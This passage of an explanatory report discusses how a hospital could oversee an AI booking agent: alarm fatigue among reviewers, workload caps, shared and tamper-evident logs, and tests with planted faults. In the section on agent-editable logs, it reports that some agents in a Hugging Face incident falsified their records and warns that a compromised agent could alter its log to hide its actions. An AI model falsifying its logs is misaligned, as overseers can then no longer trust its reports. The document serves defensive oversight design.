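A system meant to catch the effects of alarm fatigue could easily cause more of it. In the worked example, the technical stream wrongly flagged 1% of correct outputs. At 5%, matched cases would rise from about 1,520 to almost 4,000, and only about one in six would be genuine. Reviewers might then close cases by reflex, as the radiologist dismissed her alarms.

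Sidhu and colleagues advise organisations to set limits for false alarms and missed incidents, and to readjust their detectors on a schedule and after every major change. Software can also merge duplicates, so that 20 matches from the same faulty update become one case. Sidhu and colleagues say such filters must never hide severe alerts or new kinds of problem, and somebody must be able to inspect the filters' rules.

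Reid and colleagues also propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This seems the most valuable safeguard, because it limits the agent's speed instead of straining the reviewer's attention. It is also the one managers are most likely to resist, since they probably bought the agent to save time.

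Not every low-risk action needs human approval. Letting the agent send routine appointment reminders without asking would leave the clerk more time for cancellations. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people, so that they stay engaged and keep the skill to judge the agent's work.

### Records in several companies

The hospital and the company that hosts its language model each hold only part of the record. Reid and colleagues propose a shared way to verify agents' identities and a shared log that reveals tampering. Each organisation would sign the records of its own agents' actions with a cryptographic mark that others can check but not forge. A signature commits the signer to its account and makes later changes easy to detect, but it doesn't prove that the action took place.

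An industry would take years to agree on such a system. A hospital could start with something simpler. It could send its action number with every request to the model's developer, store the reference number that comes back with the reply, and require both in the contract. If a patient was harmed, the hospital could then ask for the specific log without handing over her file. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no such shared number in July 2026, so they had to link their records through stolen credentials that turned up in both investigations.

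A reference number is useless if the log it refers to no longer exists. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores no data at all, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases. A hospital that wants no data stored elsewhere would have to keep complete copies of the inputs and outputs itself. Ezell and colleagues also found no secure, standard system for sharing sensitive incident data between organisations.

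Two companies may also disagree about what the joined records mean, particularly if one of them might have to pay. The contract could name an independent party to interpret the records in such cases, but both companies would still have a stake in the outcome.

### Logs that an agent can change

An agent with broad permissions might be able to edit its own log. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could alter records to hide what it did, and some agents in the Hugging Face case did falsify theirs. The hospital should therefore have separate software write the log somewhere the agent has no permission to change or delete it. Each entry could also include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that a check of the log would show if an entry had been removed or altered.

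These measures protect an entry after software has written it, but they don't ensure that it's true. If the agent supplies a false description of what it did, a secure log will preserve that description.

The better protection is to compare the agent's log with a record that the agent didn't produce, such as the booking system's own list of cancellations. If a cancellation appears on that list without a matching entry in the agent's log or a clerk's, something is wrong even though neither list contains an error. The forged tokens in the Microsoft intrusion produced this kind of mismatch. Missing entries should therefore open a case too, although most will probably be technical glitches.

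### A test with planted faults

A hospital could test the design by planting harmless faults and counting how many it catches. It would create fictitious patients who clearly need a follow-up appointment, make the agent propose cancelling it, and disable the actual cancellation. Because the hospital knows which proposals are wrong, it can count how many the clerks approve and how many of those the joined records reveal. Months later, it could also file fictitious complaints about some of the approved cancellations to see whether anyone traces them back to the agent.

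American hospitals have done something similar for years. Staff enter fictitious patients and unsafe drug orders into the hospital's live system and record which warnings appear. Almost 3,000 hospitals took this test in 2024. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier version of the test to examine one widely used set of drug warnings. As supplied by its maker, the product caught 94% of the unsafe orders. Among the 358 hospitals that had installed it, the average share caught each year was between 61% and 69%, and in 2018 individual hospitals' scores ranged from 24% to 100%.

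Two of the study's authors work for the product's maker, which has an interest in blaming the installation. The 94% also came from a version that showed every possible warning, and some hospitals may have had good reasons to switch a few off. Even so, the gap is a strong argument for testing a monitoring system where staff use it, not only in the vendor's laboratory.

A test of the booking agent would have to be fairly large. If clerks carelessly approve 20% of the planted proposals, 1,000 planted proposals will produce about 200 joint failures. If the system finds 34% of those failures, the margin of error will be about 7 percentage points. Split among 50 hospitals, the 1,000 proposals would come to 20 each. In a network with 1,000,000 requests and 10,000 real errors, the planted proposals would raise the error rate only from 1% to 1.1%. To test the matching software alone, a hospital could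 insert pairs of finished records without involving the clerks.

Planted faults can change how people behave. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T, and people tend to miss rare targets. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. The improvement seems to have come from making the target appear more common.

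The test itself might make clerks more careful, which would be good for safety but could make the results too favourable. The extra trials in the experiment were far more frequent than the planted proposals would be, so the effect in a hospital might be much smaller. In a further experiment with two targets, the benefit was greater for the one that the researchers planted more often. A hospital that planted only wrong cancellations might therefore learn little about how well its clerks catch wrong referrals.

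Making these tests realistic is also difficult. Many countries require airports to project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, partly to identify security officers who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of these images look artificial, which could make the method less effective. If clerks could recognise fictitious patients by their odd names, the test would measure only how well they recognise tests. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying past near misses as well as invented errors. They also suggest having reviewers judge the same cases with plenty of time, to show how many of the misses are due to workload.

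The hospital should tell staff that planted faults exist, without saying when, and should stop the test if it delays care for real patients. It should also give a second team the same reading time but only the technical flags, and let them look up each review by hand. In the worked example, that team would find about 126 joint failures in 1,520 cases, compared with 680 for the team with joined records. If the real difference were small, the hospital would do better to drop the matching and spend the money on a better detector or a second reviewer.
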